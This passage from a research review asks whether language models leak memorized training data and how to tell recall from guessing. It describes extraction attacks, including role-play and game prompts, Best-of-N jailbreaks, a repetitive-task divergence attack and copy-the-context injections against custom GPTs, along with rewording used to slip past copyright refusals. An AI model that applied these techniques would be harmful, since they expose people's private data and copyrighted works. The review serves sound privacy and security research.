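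| Model | Recovered before training | Recovered after training | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 86.33% | 81.20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 12.88% | 7.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 8.78% | 8.78% |

Even before the extra training, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the correct address for 31 of the 200 people. The prompts contained no solved examples and none of the original emails, but they identified the employer, which reveals the domain. Earlier models had done far worse on addresses that did not follow an obvious pattern, so this is some of the best evidence so far that an instruction-tuned model can associate people with their addresses.

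The training raised DeepSeek's total to 74 people without changing how often it refused. Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that practice at recalling obscure facts made addresses easier to retrieve. Refusal and difficulty with retrieval therefore seem to be partly separate obstacles, and a persona that stops a model from refusing may not make the addresses easier to retrieve. The figures after training come from the best checkpoint (saved version of the model), so they probably overstate the effect a little.

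The models also named more real addresses when asked to list any they knew. DeepSeek's total rose from 50 to 83, and about 82% of the addresses it listed were real both before and after the training. If the training had only made the model invent more addresses, that share would have fallen.

None of the invented employees' addresses appeared, but this control doesn't rule out guessing, because the researchers made those addresses from a fragment of the name and two digits, which nobody could guess. Some of the real addresses may have followed a more guessable pattern missing from the list of six, such as an initial, a dot and the surname. Some of the recovered addresses could therefore be guesses, and better guessing could account for some of the rise.

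These results support the instruction-following argument more strongly than the 2023 tests did, but they also change it. All three models could already follow a request for an email address, and training instead improved their ability to find the answer.

### Copying from a retrieval store

The link between following instructions and leaking data is much clearer when the data is outside the model's weights. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for text related to the user's question and adds it to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. An attacker can ask the model to copy out the retrieved text instead.

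Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested this on a store of 1,165 Wikipedia articles. They chose articles created after 1 November 2023 so the models were unlikely to have trained on them. They sent 230 unrelated questions, each with an instruction to copy the context, and compared the output with the retrieved text.

Across four pairs of models, the instruction-tuned versions scored an average of 65.76 ROUGE-L points higher than the base versions. Larger models also tended to copy more accurately. Llama 2 Chat scored 80.4 with 7 billion weights, 83.6 with 13 billion and 89.6 with 70 billion, while Qwen1.5 Chat 72B scored 99.2. SOLAR was an exception, scoring only 46.1 with 10.7 billion weights, well below the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat.

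Qi and colleagues then attacked customized versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, whose creators had uploaded their own files. They extracted text from the files of all 25 GPTs they attacked, using no more than two requests for each. With 100 requests, they recovered 41.73% of a Harry Potter novel from one GPT and 3.22% of the Wikipedia collection from another. Because the collection was about 20 times as long as the novel, the smaller percentage amounted to more text, roughly 50,000 words compared with 32,000 from the novel.

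Better instruction following can also protect data in the prompt. Wang and colleagues put invented phone numbers, passwords and other details into a conversation and told the models not to reveal them. GPT-4 revealed none of the 18 types of information, while GPT-3.5 revealed several. When the prompt included three examples of an assistant disclosing such details, both models leaked every type. A capable model may therefore follow either the developer's instructions or the attacker's.

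These experiments show that a model's ability to follow requests can become a security weakness, but not that this ability retrieves data from its weights, because the search software has already found the text and the model only has to copy it. If the choir notice were in the store being searched, a question about lifts to choir practice could bring up Odile Marsh's number even if the model had never trained on the notice.

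Qi and colleagues looked for an effect of memorization. When they replaced the Wikipedia articles with the Harry Potter books, which Llama 2 had probably trained on, its scores rose by an average of 9.42 points. Familiar text may be easier to copy, but the researchers also switched from unrelated questions to questions about the books, and novels may be easier to copy than encyclopedia articles. Even if memorization explains the whole increase, the model still had the text in its prompt, whereas an attacker who wants data from the weights has no search engine to find the passage first.

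## Is role-play needed to get training data out of recent models?

Role-play is not needed for many kinds of training data. Without using a persona, researchers have extracted thousands of web passages from ChatGPT and most of a Harry Potter novel from three other chatbots. The method an attacker needs depends mainly on how readily the model refuses, how often the text appeared in its training data, and whether the attacker wants one particular record or any training data. Role-play could still matter for requests about particular people, but few recent studies have tested this.

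### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 memorized passages from ChatGPT for about $200 by giving it a simple, repetitive task. After a while, the model sometimes abandoned the task and began to write like a base model. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small part came word for word from the training data. The prompt contained no persona and none of the recovered text.

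The attack targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The recovered passages included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and a bitcoin address, which is a random string that nobody could guess. The longest, at over 4,000 characters, was a website's terms of service. The model produced over 93% of the passages only once, so further attempts would probably have recovered many more.

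The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for identifying information, including email addresses, phone numbers, names, birthdays and social media handles. They found that 16.9% of these outputs contained personal information that also appeared in their nine-terabyte collection of web text. Some of these matches may be coincidental, because a common name could easily appear in the collection by chance, though an email address is unlikely to. The researchers also describe the people affected as "dozens of individuals", far fewer than the number of outputs.

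But the collection missed a lot of memorized text. When the researchers searched Google by hand for passages from 494 outputs, they found matches for 150, while the collection contained matches for 70.

The verbatim-prefix attack did much worse on the same model. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from ChatGPT with the other attack and gave it everything except the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a related OpenAI model without the chat format completed 75%. Prefix tests can therefore badly underestimate what a chat model has memorized, as the later tests on Llama 2 also suggest.

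Like random prompting, the repetitive task gives an attacker no control over what the model outputs. It also worked on only one of the commercial models the researchers tried.

The researchers discovered the flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. They thank OpenAI for working with them to mitigate it. In December 2023, users reported that ChatGPT had begun interrupting such replies with a warning about its terms of use. Interrupting a reply does not remove the memorized text from the model's weights.

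*Retracing the Past* (2025) tried to turn the same behaviour into a more general method. It suggests that models are more likely to produce memorized text when they are very uncertain about the next token, and it uses prompts that create this uncertainty. The method requires no knowledge of the training data and achieved extraction rates of up to 22.2% on Llama 2 70B and 16.0% on the largest version of the first Llama model. A combined method reached 18.8% on Llama 3 Instruct 70B, an aligned model. All of these are open models, so the rates don't show what would happen with a commercial chatbot.

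### Harry Potter from its opening words

In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models. They first gave the model a short passage from the start of a book and told it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the next part of the book, they kept asking for more, sometimes hundreds of times. They supplied no further text from the book, because the model could continue from its own replies.

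Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request when asked directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used Best-of-N, a jailbreak that does not involve role-play. It submits many randomly altered versions of a prompt until one works, and the researchers allowed up to 10,000 attempts per book.

To score the results, they used near-verbatim recall, which they calculated in four steps:

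1. Find the runs of words that match the book exactly and in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard any that are still shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs if no more than ten words separate them, then discard any that are shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words that are left and divide by the number of words in the book.

The runs must also line up in the two texts, so that the method does not join unrelated passages. Suppose a model reproduces 70 words of a 1,000-word story exactly, gets one word wrong, and then reproduces the next 60. Much later, it reproduces another 40. The first two runs form a block of 130 matching words, but the run of 40 is too short to count, so near-verbatim recall is 130 / 1,000 = 13%.

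A 100-word block is very unlikely to match by coincidence. The measure probably misses some memorized text, since it doesn't count shorter runs or passages the model reproduces in the wrong order.

These are the results for the first Harry Potter book, which was the most striking case.

| Model | Jailbreak used | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
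| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, by which point it had reproduced about 3,200 words. The researchers recovered more when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, since the same request could fail and later succeed.

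Even when the researchers used "no jailbreak", the models had safeguards that they took steps to avoid. Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, so the researchers changed their settings and wording to get around this. With Claude, they asked for shorter replies because longer ones could trigger refusals.

As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training data ended. None of the models got past the first step. They also failed at the first step with *The Duchess War*, an older romance novel in a widely used collection of training books, so being in such a collection is evidently not enough to make a book extractable.

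Famous books seem easier to extract. The researchers chose most of the books because an open Llama model had memorized them heavily. Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books: the Harry Potter book, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, and GPT-4.1 produced no passage from it that met the 100-word minimum. GPT-4.1 wrote new sentences about familiar characters and events, which a reader could mistake for extraction without comparing them with the book.

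The attack still requires a short verbatim prefix. Anyone can look up the opening of a famous novel, but an attacker would struggle to get a prefix from a private text such as the invented choir notice. A model is also much less likely to have memorized such a text than a bestseller.

The tests took place in August and September 2025. All four companies have since released newer models, and these percentages don't reliably predict how those models behave. But in the tests, two leading chatbots reproduced most of a copyrighted novel without a persona or any other jailbreak.

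### Song lyrics from a title

A German court case gives better evidence about requests that don't quote the text. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data.

GEMA's lawyers got song lyrics out of ChatGPT with very simple questions, according to *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judgment of the Munich Regional Court (LG München I). They named a song and asked for its lyrics, who had written them, and what the chorus and verses were. Without searching the web, ChatGPT gave clearly recognizable versions of the lyrics, although it changed some of the words.

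A song's title often appears in its lyrics, so these prompts may have shared a few words with the target. But a title is very different from a verbatim prefix, and it contains almost none of the text that ChatGPT produced.

The tests of GPT-4o did include a mild form of role-play. The lawyers set up custom assistants as experts on song lyrics, with instructions stating that the expert knew all lyrics and could reproduce them accurately. These instructions resemble a persona prompt but lack the usual rules about ignoring restrictions. They may have made GPT-4o more likely to answer, but the results from GPT-4, which the lawyers tested through the ordinary chatbot, suggest that such a role was not essential.

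OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs, partly by testing its prompts several times. To show how a user could steer the model, OpenAI gave it 13 small word puzzles and had it combine the answers, and the result contained lines from two of the songs. The court thought this was nothing like GEMA's few simple questions. That seems right, because the puzzle answers supplied the words of the lyrics one by one, so the model could have produced the lines without having memorized either song.

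On 11 November 2025, LG München I ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. It held that memorizing the lyrics in the model counts as copying them under German law, even though nobody can point to a separate file in the model that contains them. It also held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for lyrics the model produced in reply to simple prompts. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court accepted that the copyright exception for text and data mining covers preparing training data, but not training the model.

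OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company says that the court misunderstood the technology, and that models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies of their training data that users can simply retrieve. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

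The appeal could change what legally counts as a copy, but it has little bearing on whether the extraction happened. A model that has learned statistical relationships can still reproduce a song if those relationships make the song's words very probable in the right order. The court reasonably ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex.

The case is still weak evidence about how often this happens. GEMA chose the songs, and the lawyers were looking for examples to use in court, not measuring a success rate. Popular lyrics also appear on many websites, so they are much easier to extract than a phone number that appears in one local notice.

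### Training text without any prompt

Models sometimes reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. Barmina and colleagues tested three base models, Comma and DFM Decoder (7 billion weights each) and OLMo 3 (32 billion), with prefixes, ordinary sentences, and no prompt at all. For each kind of input, they generated 10,000 outputs and looked for runs of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data.

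| What the model received | Outputs containing a 50-token match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| Nothing except a marker for the start of a document | 1.9% to 41.4% |

The ranges cover four combinations of model and training data. In three of them, the models reproduced at least as much training text with no prompt as with a verbatim prefix. OLMo 3 had the highest figure, 41.4%. DFM Decoder had the lowest, but it wrote mostly in Danish when it had no prompt, and the researchers were checking its output against an English collection.

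A prefix from a randomly chosen document ties the output to that document, which the model may not have memorized, so the extra context may not help. With no prompt, the model can write whatever is most probable at the start of a document, which is often text it saw many times in training.

Most of the long matches were repetitive text that is rarely private, such as software licences, code and standard web pages. The researchers inspected 100 long matches that OLMo 3 produced without a prompt, and 72 were coding exercises or code.

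Repetition does not fully explain these results, because the models also reproduced passages that occurred only once in the training data. Counting only those passages, the researchers found them in 6.6% of Comma's outputs without a prompt and 5.1% with a prefix. For DFM Decoder on its Danish data, the figures were 4.6% and 3.8%. A passage that appears only once is more likely to be sensitive than a software licence, but the researchers did not measure how many of these passages contained personal information.

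Even the prefixes rarely recovered a chosen document. The models produced the true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, so most of the long matches came from other documents. A model can therefore reproduce training data often even when the person prompting it has very little control over which documents it reproduces.

Barmina and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to chat models, because further training can make a model more or less likely to reproduce text. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied chat models in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They used harmless prompts and compared the replies with a snapshot of the web, because the training data of most commercial models is secret. Licences and code were again among the texts reproduced most. A match with a web page is less direct evidence than a match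 with the training data, but the study confirms that a chat model can produce output resembling extracted training data without an attack.

### Windows product keys

The best-known reports of role-play revealing secrets involve Windows product keys. In June 2023, social media users described getting keys from ChatGPT by having it play a late relative who told bedtime stories. The keys were already public, and they were generic ones, which can install Windows but not activate it.

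In July 2025, Marco Figueroa of 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems, described a similar result with GPT-4o, this time with the request framed as a guessing game. Figueroa noted that the keys were common on public forums, although one reportedly belonged to a bank.

A genuine Windows key is good evidence of memorization because nobody could work out its 25 characters from context, but a string that merely looks like a key is not good evidence. The bank's key would be the most worrying example, but ChatGPT could have memorized it only if it was in the training data, most likely because someone had already put it online.

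These cases suggest that framing a request as a game can stop a model from refusing and expose memorized text. However, they are individual demonstrations, and none compared the same requests with and without the game. They also do not show that role-play can recover information that is hard to find elsewhere; a generic Windows key, for example, could have been found with a web search.

### Personal data in 2025 and 2026

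Recent research on personal data has mostly moved away from hand-written personas. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes several alternatives. One group found in 2024 that access to a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further, can increase leakage of personal information the model had already memorized. Another group improved extraction in 2025 by adding solved examples to the prompt. In 2026, a third group found directions in models' activations that increase leakage. PIG, a privacy attack that Wang et al. published in 2025, automatically optimizes the examples placed before a request.

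Anyone with an account can write a prompt containing solved examples, but changing a model's activations requires control over the model. Such an attack is useful for learning what a model has memorized, but it poses little direct threat to people whose details are in a chatbot that only its developer can modify.

Other studies test base models without a jailbreak. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) examines how model size, amount of training and prefix length affect the repetition of personal information by Pythia, a family of open models. It argues that attackers can obtain such information without complex methods. This is plausible only for attackers who have a prefix rather than just a name.

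Zhang and Mireshghallah's test on 200 Enron employees is still the most relevant recent result for targeted requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the most correct addresses and rarely refused, so a persona could not have extracted many more by preventing refusals.

Qwen3-8B, which refused most of the requests, is a better candidate for role-play. It may have memorized more addresses than it revealed, or it may have memorized very few. Requesting the same 200 people's addresses with and without a persona, using the invented employees as a control, would help show which is true. The 2023 role-play experiment can't settle this because most of the Enron addresses ChatGPT got right were easy to guess.

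### How the routes compare

The table includes the book extractions by Liu and colleagues, which relied on training the model further instead of jailbreaking it. The percentages measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

| Model and date | Source | Data recovered | Verbatim prefix? | Jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 version | Li and colleagues | One email of about 140 words, plus Enron addresses that were mostly guessable | No | Yes, role-play |
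| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | Nasr and colleagues | Over 10,000 passages, which the attacker could not choose | No | Yes, a repetitive task |
| ChatGPT, 2023, and GPT-4o, 2025 | Public reports | Windows keys, mostly already public | No | Yes, role-play or a game |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, 2025 | Ahmed and colleagues | 76.8% and 70.3% of a Harry Potter book | Yes, a short one | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, 2025 | Ahmed and colleagues | 95.8% and 4.0% of the same book | Yes, a short one | Yes, random changes to the prompt |
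| GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2025 ruling | LG München I | Recognizable lyrics of nine songs | No, a song title | No, but GPT-4o had a "lyrics expert" role |
| Llama 2 70B, base model, 2025 | *Retracing the Past* | Extraction rate of up to 22.2% | No | No |
| OLMo 3 32B, base model, 2026 | Barmina and colleagues | Training text in 41.4% of outputs, mostly code | No, an empty prompt | No |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, 2026 | Liu and colleagues | Up to 85–90% of some books | No, plot summaries | No, but further training |
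| DeepSeek-V3.1, 2026 | Zhang and Mireshghallah | Email addresses of 31 of 200 people | No, a name and employer | No |

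## How can one tell a memorized fact from a guess?

When a role-playing chatbot gives someone's phone number, it may have memorized the number, but there are at least three other explanations. The reply can be the same in every case, as the invented example of Odile Marsh, a choir member, illustrates.

| Origin of the detail | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The model makes up a phone number | Compare it with her real number |
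| Inference | The model builds her work email address from her name and her employer's usual format | Ask about an invented colleague |
| Copying | The model repeats a number from earlier in the conversation | Remove the number from the prompt |
| Recall | The model reproduces the number in the choir notice | Rule out the other three |

An answer counts as extraction only if the model recalled it from its training data. Checking the answer against a real record rules out most made-up answers, but the model may still have guessed or copied a correct one.

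Researchers can estimate how often a guess would be right for some details. If someone knows the first six digits of a ten-digit US phone number, a random guess at the last four is right once in 10,000 attempts. Five guesses for each of 300 people would produce 0.15 correct numbers on average, so even two or three correct ones would suggest memorization. But models don't guess at random, and their success rate at guessing email addresses is much harder to estimate, so researchers have to measure it.

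### Repeat after me

Cooper and colleagues use a deliberately silly attack to show how an extraction test can mislead. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model, the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and asked it to repeat them exactly. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after its training cutoff, which it could not have memorized. The model was just copying the prompt, but without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for extraction on a huge scale.

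The original GPT-2 study identified this problem and disallowed such prompts. Cooper and colleagues instead recommend a matched comparison, which would expose the problem without a special rule. Researchers run the same test on texts the model may have memorized (candidates) and on similar texts that were not in its training data (controls).

The controls should have the same source, format and length as the candidates, and resemble them in anything else that could affect the score. Researchers must also test both groups with the same model, sampling method, way of choosing prompts and scoring. The controls then show how high a text can score without being memorized.

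### Setting a threshold

Earlier studies sometimes ran a comparison like this as an informal check. Cooper and colleagues turn it into a conformal test, a statistical test that depends only on how the candidate's score ranks among the controls' scores. The score could be the probability that the model assigns to a passage, or the share of replies that contain a particular address. For a candidate *s* and *N* controls, the conformal p-value is:

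p(*s*) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as *s*) / (*N* + 1)

A low p-value means few controls score as high as the candidate. Before looking at any scores, the researchers choose a false-positive rate α, the highest acceptable chance of claiming memorization for a text that was not in the training data. They then round α × (*N* + 1) down to a whole number, K. The candidate's score must exceed the threshold, which is the Kth-highest control score.

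With 99 controls and a false-positive rate of 5%, K is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the candidate must beat the fifth-highest control. If the six highest control scores are 0.41, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.06.

- A candidate that scores 0.07 passes. Four controls score at least as high, so its p-value is (1 + 4) / 100 = 0.05.
- A candidate that scores 0.06 fails. It ties with the fifth control, so its p-value is (1 + 5) / 100 = 0.06.

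If the model never saw the candidate either, and the candidate is the same kind of text as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five.

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 19 controls, a candidate must beat all of them to pass at the 5% level. With 18, K rounds down to zero and no candidate can pass.

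The 5% is also an average over many sets of controls. If the scores are independent and there are no ties, the paper's formulas imply that the actual rate for a particular set of 99 will usually be between about 2% and 10%. The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 200 people's addresses at this level should expect about ten false claims if the model has memorized none of them.

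Failing the test is not evidence that the model has forgotten or never saw the text. A different prompt might give a higher score.

### Short passages and whole books

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training cutoff. For each passage, they gave the model the 50 tokens before it and checked whether the model reproduced the passage exactly.

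| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token continuations, the false-positive rate was about 24% of the rate for training passages (1.84 / 7.54). About a quarter of the apparent extraction would therefore be expected from predictable text alone, but the comparison can't show which reproduced passages those are.

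At 50 tokens, a single control accounted for the entire false-positive rate, and that control turned out to contain text from the training data. This supports the usual 50-token minimum, but an email address is often closer to 10 tokens.

Longer passages also give better evidence when the score is a probability. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token continuation counted as memorized only if the model assigned it a probability above 0.95. For a 50-token continuation, the threshold was only 0.0000089. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues found memorization in 1.06% of the 10-token continuations and 2.64% of the 50-token continuations.

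The researchers tested books differently because they wanted to measure how much of a particular book a model had memorized. They compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors, and set each threshold at the highest score of any passage in the newer book. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025) was the control for *The Hunger Games*. The newer book quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen, so the researchers removed the quotations before setting the threshold.

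By this measure, Llama had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. Only one passage in *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, exceeded the threshold.

The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far too low for most attacks. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractable only if it passes the matched comparison and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts.

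### Testing guessable company addresses

The same approach could help with the company email addresses that complicate the 2023 role-play tests. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose most email addresses at a company consist of the employee's first name, a dot and their surname. A researcher uses the same role-play prompt 100 times to ask a model for one employee's address, and counts how many replies contain the correct address.

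The controls need to be just as easy to guess. The researcher could invent 99 employees with a similar mix of common and rare names, and build their addresses the same way. But invented names might differ from real ones in some way that matters, so it would be better to use people who joined the company after the model's training cutoff, if their addresses were not online before then.

Employees with unusual addresses need a separate control group. If a real address contains a nickname and a digit, the control addresses should contain randomly chosen nicknames and digits.

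| Employee's address | Replies with the correct address | Fifth-highest control | Conclusion at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the company's pattern | 58 of 100 | 62 of 100 | No evidence of memorization |
| Contains an unusual nickname and digit | 12 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Evidence of memorization |

The unusual address appears less often but is much better evidence of memorization. The model may have memorized the regular address too, but this test can't show it because the model could produce that address just as well by guessing.

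Most addresses in the 2023 role-play tests came from Enron, which has no new employees whose addresses could serve as controls. Cooper and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with the Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle can't write new ones. They suggest using the closest available texts as controls and reporting how well these match the originals.

Poorly matched controls can make the test too lenient. Zhang and Mireshghallah's invented Enron employees, for example, had addresses that were much harder to guess than ones that follow a pattern. Controls that were in the training data without the tester's knowledge can raise the threshold and hide real memorization.

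### Why coaxing raises the threshold

Role-play can increase the number of correct answers without revealing anything from memory. In the example, suppose the model usually refuses a plain question and gives the regular address in only 2 of 100 replies, and a persona raises this to 58. The same persona also gets the model to guess the invented employees' addresses, and the fifth-highest control rises to 62. The increase to 58 is therefore not evidence that the model memorized the address.

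Anything that helps the model produce candidates and controls equally, such as better instruction following, permission to guess, or hints in the prompt, will raise the threshold along with the scores. This works only if the controls get the same help. If a researcher tries 85 personas on each real employee and keeps the best result, every control needs 85 attempts too. The same applies to methods that search for a better question, such as the one by Kassem and colleagues.

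Cooper and colleagues tested a 2024 method by Schwarzschild and colleagues that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. Using Llama 2 13B and a slightly relaxed definition of success, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token string for a famous 17-token quotation by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token string for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, so the test counted a sentence as memorized that the model could not have seen. The 22-token string included some of Brunson's words.

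Llama may have memorized the Gretzky quotation, but success with this method is not enough to show that it had.

To test whether role-play helps extraction, a researcher would need to ask about real and invented employees, both with and without the persona. If the persona raises the score of a real address to 58 but the fifth-highest control reaches only 10, the model has probably memorized the address and the persona has removed a refusal. If both rise by about the same amount, the persona may only have encouraged guessing.

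### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Liu and colleagues report some of the highest extraction figures for books, up to 85–90% coverage, and argue that training the models on plot summaries revived text they had already memorized. Cooper and colleagues cite the study among works that overstate extraction by counting short matches or using prompts that reveal the target.

Coverage includes runs as short as five words, which can easily occur by chance, especially with 100 attempts per excerpt. Two results from Liu and colleagues show that we can learn little from the coverage figure alone.

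| Model and book | Coverage | Longest exact run in one reply | Runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, *The Remains of the Day* | 46.91% | 108 words | 24 |
| GPT-4o, *Conversations with Friends* | 45.06% | 21 words | 1 |

The coverage is nearly the same, but the evidence of memorization is much stronger for *The Remains of the Day*.

The summaries may also help the models reconstruct sentences. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Odile and the tenors walked home along the canal", and its summary mentions that Odile goes home with the tenors, walking along the canal. A good writer could easily produce the original sentence by chance. All nine words would count towards coverage, because Liu and colleagues exclude only phrases of at least five words that also appear in the summary.

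Neither objection explains the longest verbatim runs. A model can't plausibly assemble hundreds of consecutive words in the right order from a summary, and Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test found almost no false positives even for passages of only 50 tokens. The disagreement is mainly about the coverage percentages, not about whether the models memorized any of the books.

Liu and colleagues ran two tests relevant to these objections, although they do not present them as a reply to Cooper and colleagues. In one, they checked whether summaries that revealed more of an excerpt led to longer exact matches. On average, the summaries contained about 20% of an excerpt's main words and 57% of its proper nouns. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, none of four measures of overlap correlated above 0.09 with the length of the longest match.

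This is good evidence that the summaries don't explain the long runs, but much weaker evidence about the short runs, because the test covered only the longest match for each excerpt.

The other test estimated how much coverage occurs by chance. Liu and colleagues found average coverage of 0.90% when they compared a book directly with an unrelated book, and 11.10% when they compared it with what their trained models had written for an unrelated book. Average coverage in their main experiments was much higher, at 35.24% for books by the same author as the training novels and 48.54% for books by other authors.

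Chance matches of this kind therefore seem to account for a substantial minority of the coverage. However, the control does not measure how much the summaries help, because the models worked from summaries of a different book.

After GPT-4o was trained on machine-written stories, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest word-for-word match stayed at 18 words. This suggests that the true baseline may be higher. Some of the increase could come from memorized text reproduced in short pieces, but it could also come from better use of the summaries.

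Other evidence favours memorization. Coverage was higher for books with more ratings on Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.704), which is hard to explain if the models were only rewording summaries. The three models also tended to reproduce the same parts of each book. This is weaker evidence, because the models worked from summaries of the same excerpts and some sentences may be easier to reconstruct.

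A better control would repeat the whole procedure, including the summaries, extra training and 100 attempts per excerpt, on novels published after the models' training cutoffs. The long runs are strong evidence that the extra training revived memorized text, but until someone runs this control, the coverage figures do not reliably show how much of a book a model has memorized.

Even genuine coverage of 85% would be a total of fragments from thousands of replies, which also contain text that is not in the book. The model would not have written out 85% of a novel in order, and someone would need the original to pick out the fragments and arrange them.

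### Disclosing something and disclosing something true

Researchers studying privacy jailbreaks often first face the problem of deciding whether a reply contains private information at all. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 125,000 prompt-reply pairs from five models. The prompts used 55 jailbreak strategies to ask for 70 kinds of personal information about 50 people from the Enron emails.

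They assessed the replies with guard models, which are trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and with general language models acting as judges. These evaluators often disagreed. Some misread encoded replies. Others differed on what counts as a leak, for example whether it includes advice on where to look for someone's details, or a detail that appears in a fictional story, which is especially relevant to role-play.

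For 350 of the pairs, the researchers compared the evaluators with human labels. They report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Evaluator | Agreement with human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 12 guard models | 50.69% | −0.022 |
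| Best guard model | 69.21% | 0.343 |
| Majority vote of 5 language-model judges | 70.36% | 0.336 |
| Best language-model judge | 80.34% | 0.599 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw, better version | 85.43% | 0.708 |

The guard models' majority vote was no better than chance. People labelled 218 of the 350 replies as disclosures, so an evaluator that always answered "disclosure" would have agreed with them 62% of the time. Combining many evaluators was also worse than using the best one, presumably because several made similar mistakes.

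Nakka and colleagues built PrivacyEvalClaw, a language-model agent that can decode text, consult other evaluators and investigate why they disagree. It did better, but even a perfect score would only mean that it agreed with people about whether a reply discloses something.

It would not mean that the disclosed information was true. Nakka and colleagues state that, as far as they know, the personal details they asked for were not in the original Enron emails. A model could have learned some of them elsewhere, but many of the 218 disclosures were probably invented. For a request for Odile Marsh's phone number, there are really three separate questions:

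- **Does the reply give a phone number for her?** A person or an automated evaluator can usually tell by reading it.
- **Is the number hers?** This requires a reliable record.
- **Did the model recall it from its training data?** This requires a matched comparison, or a detail that is practically impossible to guess.

A study can answer the first question very accurately without providing evidence on the other two. For example, Deng and colleagues' success rates for privacy jailbreaks concern only the first question, and Li and colleagues' results for email addresses answer only the first two.

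A false disclosure can still cause harm. If the invented phone number belongs to someone else, that person may get the calls. But this is a different problem from training data extraction, and removing Odile Marsh's details from the training set would not prevent it.

### Do jailbreaks make answers less accurate?

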